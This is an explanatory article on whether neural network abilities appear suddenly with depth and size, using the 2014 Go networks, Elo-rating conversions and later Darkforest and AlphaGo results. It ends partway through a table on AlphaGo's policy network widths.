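# Whether deeper and larger neural networks gain abilities suddenly: the early Go evidence and later tests

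## Network depth, network size and what counts as a jump

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numbers arranged in layers. Designers can make a network deeper by adding layers, or larger by adding more of these numbers. Both changes tend to improve performance, but researchers disagree about whether performance improves steadily or whether some abilities are missing at one size and present at the next.

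An early claim of a sudden gain comes from research on the board game Go. In December 2014, four researchers from the University of Toronto and Google posted *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015), a paper on networks that choose Go moves. They wrote that "this increase in depth and size leads to a qualitative jump in performance". Their best network, with 12 layers, won 97 percent of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program, while their smallest won about 3 percent.

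AI forecasters care whether claims like this are right. If performance climbs steadily with size, a developer can train a few small networks, fit a curve to their scores and estimate how well a much larger one will do. If abilities appear suddenly, those scores will be of little help in predicting them. In a 2022 definition quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), Jason Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending a scaling law (a fitted formula that relates performance to size, data or computation) from the small models.

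Sudden gains matter more when the ability is more powerful. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts considers a sudden leap in progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It says such a leap would make it more likely that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, or that a single deployment matters far more than any before it. How much to prepare for those outcomes depends partly on how likely a leap is.

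### Layers, width and parameters

The University of Oxford's lecture notes *Neural Networks* (2025) give the example of a small network that takes in an image of a handwritten digit as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Its first layer has 16 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A second layer of 16 units does the same to the 16 results of the first. An output layer of 10 units then gives one score for each possible digit. The two layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

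Depth is the number of layers a network applies one after another, here three if the output layer counts. Width is the number of units in each layer, here 16 in both hidden layers. The parameter count is the number of learned weights, biases included:

$$784 \cdot 16 + 16 + 16 \cdot 16 + 16 + 16 \cdot 10 + 10 = 13{,}002$$

"Size" below means this count. Depth and size can change largely independently. A third hidden layer of 16 units would add only 272 parameters to this network, about 2 percent. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise the count to 26,506 without changing the depth.

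Most Go networks use convolutional layers, which have filters instead of units that each take the whole input. A filter is a small grid of weights that the program applies at every point of the board, so that it can recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere. A 3 × 3 filter covers a point and its eight neighbours. Width here means the number of filters in a layer. A layer of 128 such filters that receives the output of another 128 has 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 weights, and every further layer of the same kind adds as many again. Adding layers therefore makes the network larger as well as deeper, unless the designer narrows it to compensate. Doubling the number of filters in every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights. The best network of Maddison and colleagues had 2.3 million parameters.

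A network's weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this millions of times with further examples. In supervised learning the right answers come from people, as when a network learns to predict the moves of expert Go players. In reinforcement learning they come from the results of the network's own attempts, such as games against itself. Researchers test a trained network on examples they kept out of training; Maddison and colleagues held back 2 million of their 29.4 million positions. Because the starting weights and usually the order of the examples are random, two training runs of the same design end with different weights and sometimes very different abilities. A number called the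 seed fixes the random choices of a run.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, with Black going first. The standard board has 19 lines each way and 361 points, though people also play on 13 × 13 and 9 × 9 boards. Stones do not move once placed. The British Go Association's *How to Play* calls the empty points directly beside a stone, horizontally or vertically, its liberties. Touching stones of one colour form a string and share their liberties. A player captures an enemy string by occupying its last liberty, then removes it from the board. A string or group that surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, can never be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The ko rule prevents endless recapture by forbidding a player to recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

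The game ends when both players pass in a row. The American Go Association's short rules (1991) allow two ways of counting. One is area counting, which the 2014 games used under Chinese rules. Each player scores a point for every living stone and every empty point those stones surround. White also receives compensation for moving second, commonly 7.5 points, and the half point prevents draws.

Go players state their strength in grades. A difference of one grade is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game. Amateur grades run through the kyu levels and then up from 1 dan, so a 6 dan player is a strong amateur.

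A Go program can use a neural network alone, playing the move the network scores highest. It can also use the network to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations before the program chooses a move. Search makes the program stronger, so results with search do not show how well the network plays alone.

### From rating to win rate

Experimenters score game-playing networks mainly in three ways. Move-prediction accuracy is the share of positions in which the network's first choice is the move the expert played. Win rate is the share of games it wins against some fixed opponent. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, places all the players in a pool on one scale of strength. If one player's rating exceeds another's by $d$ points, that player's expected score is

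$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0.

A simple model of competition lies behind the formula, as Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain. Give every player a strength $\gamma$, and suppose that player A's expected score against player B is $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$. The rating is then $400 \log_{10} \gamma$. An advantage of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every gain of 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.2, whether the player is weak or strong. The win rate behaves quite differently:

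| Rating advantage over the opponent | Odds of winning | Expected score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% | |
| −200 | 1 to 3.2 | 24% | 15 points |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 26 points |
| +200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 26 points |
| +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 15 points |

Suppose the five rows are five networks, each twice the size of the one before, and every doubling adds exactly 200 rating points. Although the rating rises steadily, the win rate starts low, climbs steeply through the middle and levels off. Including weaker networks of the same family would make the rise look even more sudden, because the expected score is only 1 percent at 800 points below the opponent and 3 percent at 600 below. Someone who tested only those weaker networks would conclude that doubling the size does almost nothing. The slope of the curve is proportional to $E(1-E)$, which is greatest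 at an even score. One rating point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the win rate there, but only about a third of that at 91 percent.

The choice of opponent decides where the steep part falls. Against a stronger program, the same five networks would seem to take off later.

Inverting the formula gives $d = 400 \log_{10}\big(E/(1-E)\big)$, which converts a win rate back into a rating advantage. The conversion is reliable for win rates near 50 percent but unreliable near 0 or 100 percent. A rise from 50 to 52 percent is worth 14 points, but a rise from 96 to 98 percent is worth 124, so a few lucky games between strongly unequal players can look like a big gain in rating. A network that loses every game has no finite rating. The formula also assumes that one number describes a player's strength against every opponent, and ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable. Neumann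 and Gros saw more scatter when they rated their networks only from games against a perfect player than when they used the whole pool. Their ratings also flattened out as networks approached perfect play, where no increase in size could help.

If every doubling of size adds the same number of rating points, strength grows as a fixed power of size, $\gamma \propto N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the parameter count and a tenfold increase in $N$ adds $400\alpha$ rating points. The imaginary networks above would have an $\alpha$ of about 1.7. Neumann and Gros note that researchers sometimes overlooked such scaling laws in earlier work on games, because on an Elo scale they appear as straight lines against the logarithm of size.

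### Jumps with size and jumps against trend

In these debates, "jump" can mean an improvement over earlier programs or an improvement from making networks larger and deeper, and the 2014 paper supports both meanings. Maddison and colleagues introduced their "qualitative jump" just after noting that earlier Go networks had typically had one fairly small hidden layer, so they were comparing a new program with old ones. Later in the paper, they compared networks of several depths and widths that they had trained themselves, and called the larger and deeper ones "qualitatively better".

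A jump with size is a gain between two neighbouring network sizes that is much larger than the gains at nearby sizes. A jump against trend is a gain at one date that is much larger than earlier yearly progress would predict. Each can happen without the other. A laboratory that suddenly spends twenty times as much on training can get years ahead of the trend, even if the ratings of its networks rise steadily with size. A family of networks may also improve abruptly at some size without setting a record, because programs of another kind already play at that level.

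AI Impacts measures jumps against the past trend in years, using a method described in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researcher divides the improvement since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtracts the years that passed. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only 5 years, so the jump is 95 years.

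AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure. Because the measure subtracts the elapsed time, it records no jump if nothing improves for a century and then the whole century's expected progress comes at once.

The measure is useful to forecasters because it puts different kinds of things on one scale. Its weakness is that researchers decide by eye where a trend begins and whether it is linear or exponential, and the result can depend on these choices. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts reports eleven jumps of between 10 and 100 years in the tonnage of Royal Navy warships measured against the usual linear or exponential trends, but none of more than ten years against a hyperbolic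 one. A figure in years also doesn't show how performance depends on network size. Measuring that requires training networks of different sizes under the same conditions.

### Five checks on a claimed jump

Even then, a pair of percentages from two networks shows very little about whether an ability appeared suddenly. Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that an ability is defined partly by the models compared, the test questions and the scoring rule, so a claim of sudden emergence has to name all three. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong with such a claim.

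1. Did the experimenters vary depth alone? Neumann and Gros kept the number of layers fixed and changed the width from 4 to 256 units, so their results concern size and leave depth open. Other experimenters raise depth and width together, and then nobody can tell which of the two helped. The distinction can matter a great deal. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, changed each separately in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they trained to add numbers. Networks with a single layer never learned to add numbers longer than those in their training examples, however wide they were. When the experimenters held the width at a generous setting and added layers, highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers. That is a candidate for a critical depth: a depth below which a network fails at a task and above which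 it largely succeeds.

2. How closely did the sizes lie together? Any steady trend produces a big difference across a big enough gap. Two convolutional networks whose widths differ by a factor of eight differ by a factor of up to 64 in weights, or six doublings. Dividing the gain by the number of doublings makes such a comparison fairer, but it cannot show whether the whole gain came in one of the six. AI Impacts takes a similar line with historical records: where it suspects that earlier data are missing, it does not treat the next point as a possible jump.

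3. How many training runs were there at each size? Scaling curves usually show one, according to Zhao and colleagues, who trained their small networks from hundreds of seeds. Some seeds gave a sudden rise with size and others a nearly straight line, on the same data and with the same settings. Around certain sizes the runs fell into two clusters, failures and successes, and greater size mostly moved runs from one cluster to the other. A little arithmetic shows how misleading a single run can then be. Say that every run either fails or succeeds outright, and that the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. With one run per size, the chart will show a clean switch from failure to success about 54 percent of the time, although the underlying chance rises in perfectly even steps. Actual language models show the same kind of luck. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues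 (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes.

4. Does the step survive a continuous measure? Win rates can be turned into ratings. For move prediction, the probability that a network gives to the expert's move is a finer measure than whether that move came first. Scores that demand an exactly correct answer are especially prone to showing false thresholds, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends comparing continuous scores across several sizes and seeds before anyone infers a change in what the model has learned. Some steps do survive. Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing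 score for their addition problems with the model's largest loss on any single symbol of the answer, and the runs still fell into two clusters. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps and not others.

5. Did the smaller networks predict the larger one? A curve can be steep and still hold no surprise. Take the two weakest networks in the table above, with win rates of 9 and 24 percent. Extending the percentages in a straight line gives 39 percent for the next network, while extending the ratings gives 50, which is correct. From the third and fourth networks, the straight line through the percentages leads to an impossible 102 percent. A fair test fits the formula to the small networks first and only then looks at the large one. A smooth curve drawn afterwards through all the points proves much less, since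 a flexible enough formula will pass close to almost any set of results.

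## The 2014 Go networks

Before 2014, programs that chose Go moves purely by imitating experts played badly. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever, later a co-author of the 2014 paper, and Vinod Nair trained small convolutional networks on records of expert games. Their networks typically had one hidden layer of fifteen 7 × 7 filters. The best single network, with fewer than 10,000 parameters, picked the expert's move in about 35 percent of positions. That matched the best methods of the time, but according to Maddison and colleagues it was not enough to play Go "at any reasonable level".

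In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Clark and Storkey describe several other attempts that ended the same way. In 2003, Erik van der Werf and colleagues built a network that predicted 25 percent of professional moves but lost consistently to GNU Go. They took this as confirmation that a move predictor alone could not play a strong game. Ten years later, a system with hand-designed features predicted 41 percent, and its developers did not call it a strong player either.

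The strongest programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many quick games from it to the end and counting who wins. The moves in these games, called rollouts, are random or chosen with little computation.

### Inputs, layers and training

Maddison and colleagues took 160,000 games from the online KGS Go Server. They call these professional games in their abstract, although the players varied in rank and weak dan players contributed more games than strong ones. A network that imitated everyone equally would mostly learn to play like the weaker players, so the team added the rank of the player to move as an input. When the network played games, they set this input to 9 dan so that it would predict the move of a very strong player.

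The games yielded 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move the player chose. The team set aside whole games for testing, so no test position came from a game the network had trained on.

A position enters the network as 36 grids of zeros and ones, each with one entry per point of the board. Three grids mark the black stones, the white stones and the empty points. Others give the liberties of each string, the legal moves, the order of the last five moves, the number of stones a move would capture and the liberties it would leave. Nine grids encode the player's rank. The last grid marks moves that would win a ladder, a forced chase that can run diagonally across the whole board. The ladder grid helped a little, and the researchers thought the results would be much the same without it.

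The largest network in the comparison has 12 hidden layers with 128 filters each, followed by an output layer that is not included in the layer count. Filters in the first layer cover 5 × 5 points, and later ones cover 3 × 3. Every layer keeps the full 19 × 19 grid. Each filter has a separate bias for every point of the board, so the network can treat a corner differently from the centre. The output layer scores all 361 points, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

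The team trained 50 copies of a network in parallel on 50 graphics processors, with each copy making 25 passes through the data. A single processor then made three more passes with smaller and smaller adjustments. The team also flipped and rotated positions at random, because a Go position has the same meaning in all eight orientations. The 10-layer network scored 55 percent on the training positions and 54.5 percent on the test positions, so it had memorised very little. The team took this as a sign that there was room for improvement.

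In the main comparison each network plays alone, without tree search.

### Win rates turned into ratings

The comparison covers five networks. Four have 128 filters per layer and differ in depth, and the fifth has 3 layers of only 16 filters each. Each network played against GNU Go's highest level, and GNU Go also refereed the games. The team discarded duplicate games, which can occur when a network always plays the same move in a given position. Judging by the standard errors, each network seems to have played roughly 270 to 370 games.

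For the 12-layer network, which won 97.2 percent of its games, the conversion from win rate to rating advantage gives

$$\frac{0.972}{0.028} \approx 34.7, \qquad \log_{10} 34.7 \approx 1.54, \qquad 400 \times 1.54 = 616$$

so it stands 616 points above GNU Go. The smallest network won 3.4 percent. Its odds were 0.034/0.966, or about 0.035, the logarithm is −1.453, and the rating comes out at −581. The table gives the same conversion for all five. Its parameter counts come from a formula that Aja Huang posted when Maddison and colleagues answered questions on the Computer-go mailing list in December 2014, applied here to the smaller networks as well.

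| Hidden layers | Filters per layer | Parameters | Accuracy | Wins against GNU Go | Rating relative to GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.04 million | 37.5% | 3.4 ± 1.1% | −581 ± 58 |
| 3 | 128 | 0.55 million | 48.0% | 61.8 ± 2.6% | +84 ± 19 |
| 6 | 128 | 1.13 million | 51.2% | 84.4 ± 1.9% | +293 ± 25 |
| 10 | 128 | 1.91 million | 54.5% | 94.7 ± 1.2% | +501 ± 42 |
| 12 | 128 | 2.29 million | 55.2% | 97.2 ± 0.9% | +616 ± 57 |

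The largest single gain came from widening the 3-layer network from 16 filters to 128, which added about 665 rating points. Increasing the depth from 3 layers to 12 at a fixed width added about 530.

That second gain came at a fairly even pace. The networks gained 210 points from 3 to 6 layers (70 per added layer), 208 from 6 to 10 (52 per layer), and 115 from 10 to 12 (58 per layer). Over the same steps, the win rate rose by 23, 10 and 3 percentage points. This apparent slowdown comes from the win-rate scale, which levels off near 100 percent.

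Maddison and colleagues supported their claim of a qualitative difference by contrasting the largest and smallest networks, which are about 1,200 rating points apart and differ in both depth and width. The team widened the networks first and then deepened them, and in that order width accounts for a little over half of the rating difference. The split might be different if they had deepened the networks first, but this can't be checked because the comparison includes no 12-layer network with 16 filters.

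Move-prediction accuracy followed much the same pattern, and the team could measure it far more precisely, on 2 million positions. It rose by 10.5 percentage points with width and then by 3.2, 3.3 and 0.7 points with the three increases in depth. The accuracies and a few match results would have been enough to predict the other results. When rating is plotted against accuracy, a straight line from the smallest network to the 10-layer one rises by about 64 rating points for each percentage point of accuracy and passes within 3 rating points of both networks in between. Extended to the accuracy of the 12-layer network, the line gives a win rate of 96 percent, compared with the 97 percent observed.

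### How much the five networks can show

The depth series has only four points, so there could be a sudden jump between two of them. If the seventh, eighth and ninth layers had added nothing and the tenth had added all 208 rating points, the table would look the same. The figures do roughly rule out a large jump on top of steady growth, because no interval between tested depths gained much more per layer than its neighbours.

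Sampling error makes even that conclusion less certain for the deepest networks. The 10-layer network lost about 18 games and the 12-layer network about 9, so the gain of 115 points comes from a difference of about nine games and has a standard error of about 70. The gain from 3 to 6 layers is much more certain, at 210 ± 32. These errors reflect only chance in the games and not variation between training runs, because the table has just one run of each design.

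The deeper networks were also larger. The 12-layer network has about four times as many parameters as the 3-layer one of the same width, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more layers from that of more weights. A better test would have narrowed the deeper networks until their parameter counts matched those of the shallower ones.

The shape of the curve also depends on the horizontal axis, and it bends upward when plotted against the logarithm of size. Doubling the depth from 3 to 6 layers roughly doubled the parameters and added 210 points, while doubling it again to 12 added 323. This slight upward bend is the only hint of acceleration in the data, and it may be due to chance, since the 113-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 80.

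A forecaster who had seen only the 3-layer and 6-layer networks with 128 filters, and who assumed a constant gain per layer, would have predicted win rates of 96 and 98 percent at 10 and 12 layers. Assuming a constant gain per doubling of parameters would have given 93 and 95 percent. The actual win rates, 94.7 and 97.2 percent, fall between these predictions, so the 12-layer network would not have surprised a forecaster using either rule.

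The evidence for width is thinner. Widening the network eightfold, from 16 to 128 filters, multiplied its parameters by about 15, or almost four doublings, with no network in between. The rating rose by an average of about 170 points per doubling of parameters, less than the average for added depth. A side experiment gives one clue to how evenly the gain was spread. A 3-layer network with 64 filters and a reduced set of inputs reached 43.3 percent accuracy, between the 37.5 percent of the 16-filter network and the 48.0 percent of the 128-filter one. If the missing inputs would have helped, more than half of the gain in accuracy had arrived by 64 filters. The gain in accuracy, at least, does not seem to have come only with the last doubling of width.

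All of these ratings come from games against a single opponent, GNU Go. The 12-layer network also played stronger programs. It won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, a search program, when Pachi ran 100,000 rollouts per move. If the rating differences from the GNU Go games carried over to Pachi, the 3-layer network would have won about 0.6 percent of its games, the 6-layer network about 2 percent, and the 10-layer network about 6 percent. On a chart of these win rates, the ability to beat Pachi would seem to be just emerging at 10 layers.

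Results against a second opponent allow a rough check on the conversion, but only for two networks from different teams. Clark and Storkey's network won 86 percent of its games against GNU Go, which puts it about 300 points below the 12-layer network. Both networks also played Fuego 1.1, another search program. Huang reported to the mailing list that the 12-layer network won 33 percent of its games against Fuego at 10 seconds per move. Clark and Storkey's network had won 12 percent against Fuego running on slower hardware. The gap between these results is about 220 points, though Huang's Fuego was probably the harder opponent because it ran on a faster machine. Huang considered the two results consistent.

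### A less accurate network that played better

Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, independently reached similar results at almost the same time. Their work is a reason not to infer a network's playing strength from its move-prediction accuracy.

The Edinburgh group trained its smaller network on professional games from the Games of Go on Disk collection. The network has four convolutional layers, with 48 filters in the first and 32 in each of the others, followed by a fully connected layer in which every output receives input from every point of the board. It predicted 36.8 percent of expert moves. The network by Maddison and colleagues with that level of accuracy lost nearly every game to GNU Go, and the linear relation between accuracy and rating predicts that a network with 36.8 percent accuracy would win less than 3 percent of its games. The Edinburgh network won 71 percent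 of 200 games against GNU Go under Chinese rules.

That's an error of almost 800 points on the rating scale. The 3-layer network with 128 filters is a fairer comparison than the 16-filter network because it is closer in size to the Edinburgh network, which by a rough count has about half a million separate weights, most of them in the fully connected layer. The Edinburgh network was 11 points less accurate than that 3-layer network but about 70 rating points stronger.

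The most likely explanation is that the Edinburgh team left out the previous moves and gave its networks only the current position. Experts very often reply near the opponent's last move, so knowing that move makes prediction much easier. When Sutskever and Nair removed the previous moves from the input to one of their networks in 2008, its accuracy dropped from 34.6 to 21.8 percent. Clark and Storkey feared that a network with this information would learn to play near the last move and neglect the rest of the position. They also expected this habit to hurt the network's play in actual games, where the opponent is often much weaker than an expert and the last move may not need a reply.

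They did not test the idea by training the same network with and without the earlier moves. Neither did Maddison and colleagues, who called it an interesting hypothesis that their work did not address. The 12-layer network had the earlier moves as input and was the strongest of all, so this input doesn't prevent strong play, but it does make the two teams' accuracies hard to compare. David Silver, a co-author of Maddison's, guessed on the mailing list that the best Edinburgh network would have come close to 50 percent accuracy with the extra inputs. That would put it near the 6-layer network in accuracy, and the two had won similar shares of their games against GNU Go, 86 and 84 percent respectively.

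The training games also had an effect. Clark and Storkey trained their larger, eight-layer design once on professional games and once on games from the KGS server. The network trained on professional games had the lower accuracy, 41.1 percent against 44.4, which may be because professional moves are harder to predict. It still did at least as well against GNU Go, winning 87 percent of games under Chinese rules, compared with 86 percent for the network trained on KGS games.

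Maddison and colleagues also changed the strength of a single network without changing its weights, by setting its rank input to 1 dan, 5 dan or 9 dan. At these settings it won 49, 60 and 68 percent of its games, respectively, against a fixed 10-layer opponent. The change from 1 dan to 9 dan is worth about 135 rating points, somewhat more than the measured gain from adding the last two layers.

Human players also differed in strength from networks with similar accuracy. Huang, a 6 dan amateur, guessed 52 percent of the expert moves, and the 12-layer network guessed 55 percent. The paper's table lists the human 6 dan as winning every game against GNU Go, while the 6-layer network, with nearly the same accuracy, lost about one game in six. Huang's score has a standard error of 5.8 points, which implies a test of only about 75 positions, and Silver wrote that Huang was tired during the test.

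The smaller and larger Edinburgh networks, both trained on professional games, had five and eight layers. The larger network's rating against GNU Go was about 175 points higher under Chinese rules and 280 points higher under Japanese rules, or between 58 and 93 points per added layer. The lower figure falls within the range of the other team's results. But the larger network also had more filters in most of its layers, so some of the gain came from width, and two networks are too few to show the shape of the curve relating rating to depth.

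### How much of the board each depth can see

In Go, groups of stones can stretch across the board, and a fight in one corner may depend on stones in another. A shallow convolutional network combines information only from nearby points. If good play required combining information from the whole board, performance might jump at the depth where a network could first do this.

The architecture fixes how far the view extends. Say that a network "sees" one point from another if a stone on the first can affect the score that the layers compute for the second. A 5 × 5 filter reaches two points in each direction, and every 3 × 3 filter after it reaches one further. A network with $D$ hidden layers has one layer of the first kind and $D - 1$ of the second, and Huang's formula shows that the output layer uses 3 × 3 filters too. The total reach is therefore

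$$2 + (D - 1) + 1 = D + 2$$

points in each direction. With 3 layers, a point sees an 11 × 11 square around itself. On a 19 × 19 board the central point lies 9 points from every edge, so it first sees the whole board at 7 layers. A corner point needs a reach of 18 to see the opposite corner, which takes 16 layers, more than any of these networks had.

| Hidden layers | Reach in each direction | Share of the board an average point sees | Points that see the whole board | Rating points per layer since the row above |
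|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 25% | 0 of 361 | |
| 6 | 8 | 48% | 0 of 361 | 70 |
| 10 | 12 | 78% | 49 of 361 | 52 |
| 12 | 14 | 89% | 121 of 361 | 58 |

The network's output for the centre point can first depend on the whole board somewhere between 6 and 10 layers, and the gain per layer is lowest in this interval. So there is no sign of a critical depth at which the network starts to play well because it can use information from the whole board.

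A wider reach may still have helped. As layers are added, the share of the board within reach of an average point grows gradually, and the rating rose by about 7 to 10 points for each extra percentage point of the board. The results are evidence only against a threshold. Reach, depth and parameter count all increased together, so reach explains the results about as well as the other two do.

Two other facts make a threshold at full view less plausible. Widening the 3-layer network brought the largest gain in the experiment, 665 rating points, without extending its view of the board. Even the shallow networks also had some information about stones beyond their view, because ordinary program code had calculated it for the input grids. The liberty count of a long string depends on points far from any given stone in it, and the ladder grid contains the outcome of a chase that may end on the other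 side of the board.

The Edinburgh design avoids the limit because its fully connected final layer links every output to the whole board, however many layers are below it. Clark and Storkey found that this kind of final layer generally worked better than a convolutional one, but that its advantage shrank as the networks grew. The larger networks in their experiments were often deeper too, so their convolutional layers may already have drawn on a wide area of the board, which could explain the shrinking advantage. Clark and Storkey did not test this explanation.

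### What "qualitative jump" can mean here

The phrase is fair as a comparison with earlier Go networks. In 2008, Sutskever and Nair's best single network predicted about 35 percent of moves and could barely play. In 2014, the 12-layer network predicted 55 percent and, without any search, won 46 percent of its games against MoGo running 100,000 rollouts per move. MoGo was the first strong program to use Monte Carlo tree search. Van der Werf, whose own predictor had lost to GNU Go, wrote to the mailing list that the result was so impressive it seemed "a bit suspicious".

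Accuracy also rose much faster than before. The move predictor in CrazyStone, a strong search program, reached 35 percent in 2007, and the best feature-based system reached 41 percent in 2013, an average gain of about one percentage point a year. The rise from 41 to 55 percent within about a year is a jump of roughly 13 years on the measure AI Impacts uses. That figure is imprecise because the earlier trend is based on only two points, and the systems had different inputs and learned from different collections of games.

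Most of that advance seems to come from size. The smallest of the 2014 networks was trained on the same 27 million positions as the largest, with the same detailed inputs and training method, and it had three hidden layers where the 2008 network had one. Yet it reached only 37.5 percent and lost almost every game to GNU Go, which is not far from the level of networks in 2008. The large leap over earlier work was therefore a series of smaller gains as the team widened and deepened its networks. Researchers had gone from very small networks to much larger ones without publishing results for the sizes in between.

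Go programs in general did not make a comparable leap in strength in 2014. With 100,000 rollouts per move, Pachi still beat the 12-layer network in 89 percent of games, and Fuego beat it in 87.5 percent. The network was, however, a promising component for a search program. When Maddison and colleagues combined it with a tree search of 100,000 rollouts per move, the combination beat the network alone in 87 percent of games, a gain of about 325 rating points.

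"Qualitative" might also mean that the larger networks had skills that the smaller ones lacked. The paper examines a game that the 12-layer network won against Fuego and reports good shape, standard corner sequences and competent ko fights. It does not look for the same skills in the 3-layer and 6-layer networks, so the game does not show when each skill appeared or whether it appeared suddenly.

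Maddison and colleagues reported that even the 12-layer network sometimes lost track of the whole board and played as if it had misjudged whether large groups were alive or dead. At that depth, the network's evaluation of an average point could draw on 89 percent of the board, so access to most of the board was not enough to solve the problem. They suggested that tree search could make up for this weakness because it handles such global questions well. They did not report how often these mistakes occurred at each depth, which would have shown whether deeper networks were gradually getting better at judging large groups or had not yet learned to do it at all.

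## Larger Go networks since 2015

For about two years after Maddison and colleagues published their results, the leading Go networks grew wider but no deeper. The best network in that work had 12 hidden layers with 128 filters each. Facebook's Darkforest, in 2015, had 12 layers with 384 filters. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, choosing candidate moves with a network of 12 hidden layers and 192 filters. The version that beat the top professional Lee Sedol in March 2016 had the same depth but 256 filters per layer. Go networks became much deeper in 2017, when DeepMind adopted a design that makes deep networks easier to train.

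### Darkforest

Darkforest learned from KGS games, as the 2014 networks had. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) compared four designs by move-prediction accuracy. With 12 layers, accuracy was 57.1 percent with 384 filters and 57.3 percent with 512. At 512 filters, adding layers lowered accuracy to 56.6 percent at 16 layers and 56.4 percent at 17.

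In the one Darkforest comparison that varied depth at a fixed width, deeper networks did slightly worse. The test games contain millions of positions, so luck in the choice of positions can't explain the difference, but each design has only one figure and results vary between training runs. A plausible cause is that deep networks of this plain kind are hard to train, because every correction has to pass back through all the layers. Tian and Zhu used 12 layers and 384 filters for their main playing experiments and gave no win rates for the deeper designs.

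They trained three networks of this shape and tested them, without search, against Pachi running 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts per move. The brackets show ratings relative to Pachi, converted from the win rates.

| Network | Filters | Wins against Pachi, 10,000 rollouts | Wins against Pachi, 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network of 2014 | 128 | 47.4% (−18) | 11.0% (−363) |
| darkforest | 384 | 67.3% (+125) | 23.3% (−207) |
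| darkfores1 | 384 | 86.7% (+326) | 51.7% (+12) |
| darkfores2 | 384 | 94.3% (+487) | 73.7% (+179) |

The first Darkforest network was about 150 points stronger than the 2014 network. The other two added another 360 to 390 points with no more layers or filters. For darkfores1, Tian and Zhu switched to professional games, gave the network a few more inputs and trained it to predict the next three moves instead of one. For darkfores2, they adjusted the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the weights. Predicting two or three moves instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points but barely changed how accurately the network predicted the next move.

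The Darkforest team also trained a network with 144 filters, to match the 2014 network in parameter count. It won 43 percent of its games against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts when Pachi was allowed to think during its opponent's turns, and 56 percent when it was not. The 2014 network had won 47 percent, so at equal size the two teams' networks were about equally strong. If the 144-filter network had the same training as the first Darkforest network, widening it to 384 filters added about 170 rating points for a sevenfold increase in weights, or 60 points per doubling. That is a modest gain, and there are no results for intermediate widths to show how evenly strength increased.

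These estimates depend heavily on the opponent. The first Darkforest network and the 2014 network each won about 97 percent of their games against GNU Go. Against Fuego, the Darkforest network was ahead by about 350 rating points at 100,000 rollouts and 530 at 10,000. Differences in hardware and settings may account for some of this, but a single rating does not describe these networks well.

Adding a tree search nearly eliminated the differences between the three Darkforest networks. Without search, darkfores2 was about 360 points stronger than darkforest against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts. With a search of 5,000 rollouts per move, they won 95.5 and 94.4 percent of their games, a difference of 40 points. The weaker network gained far more from search. With 1,000 rollouts, darkforest won 90 percent of its games against the same network without search, while darkfores2 won 62.5 percent in the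 same test. Someone who tested only the complete programs would have concluded that the network hardly mattered.

### Widening AlphaGo's policy network

AlphaGo's policy network gives each move a probability, as the 2014 networks did, and its value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained the policy network at several widths on KGS games, always with 12 hidden layers, and played each version against the 192-filter version used in the match with Fan Hui. The parameter counts below follow from the published layer sizes.

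| Filters | Parameters | Accuracy | Wins without search | Rating without search | Wins with search | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.8 million | 54.6% | 36% | −100 | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 | 3.9 million | 55.4% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 | 6.8 million | 55.9% | 67% | +123 | 55% | 7.1 ms |

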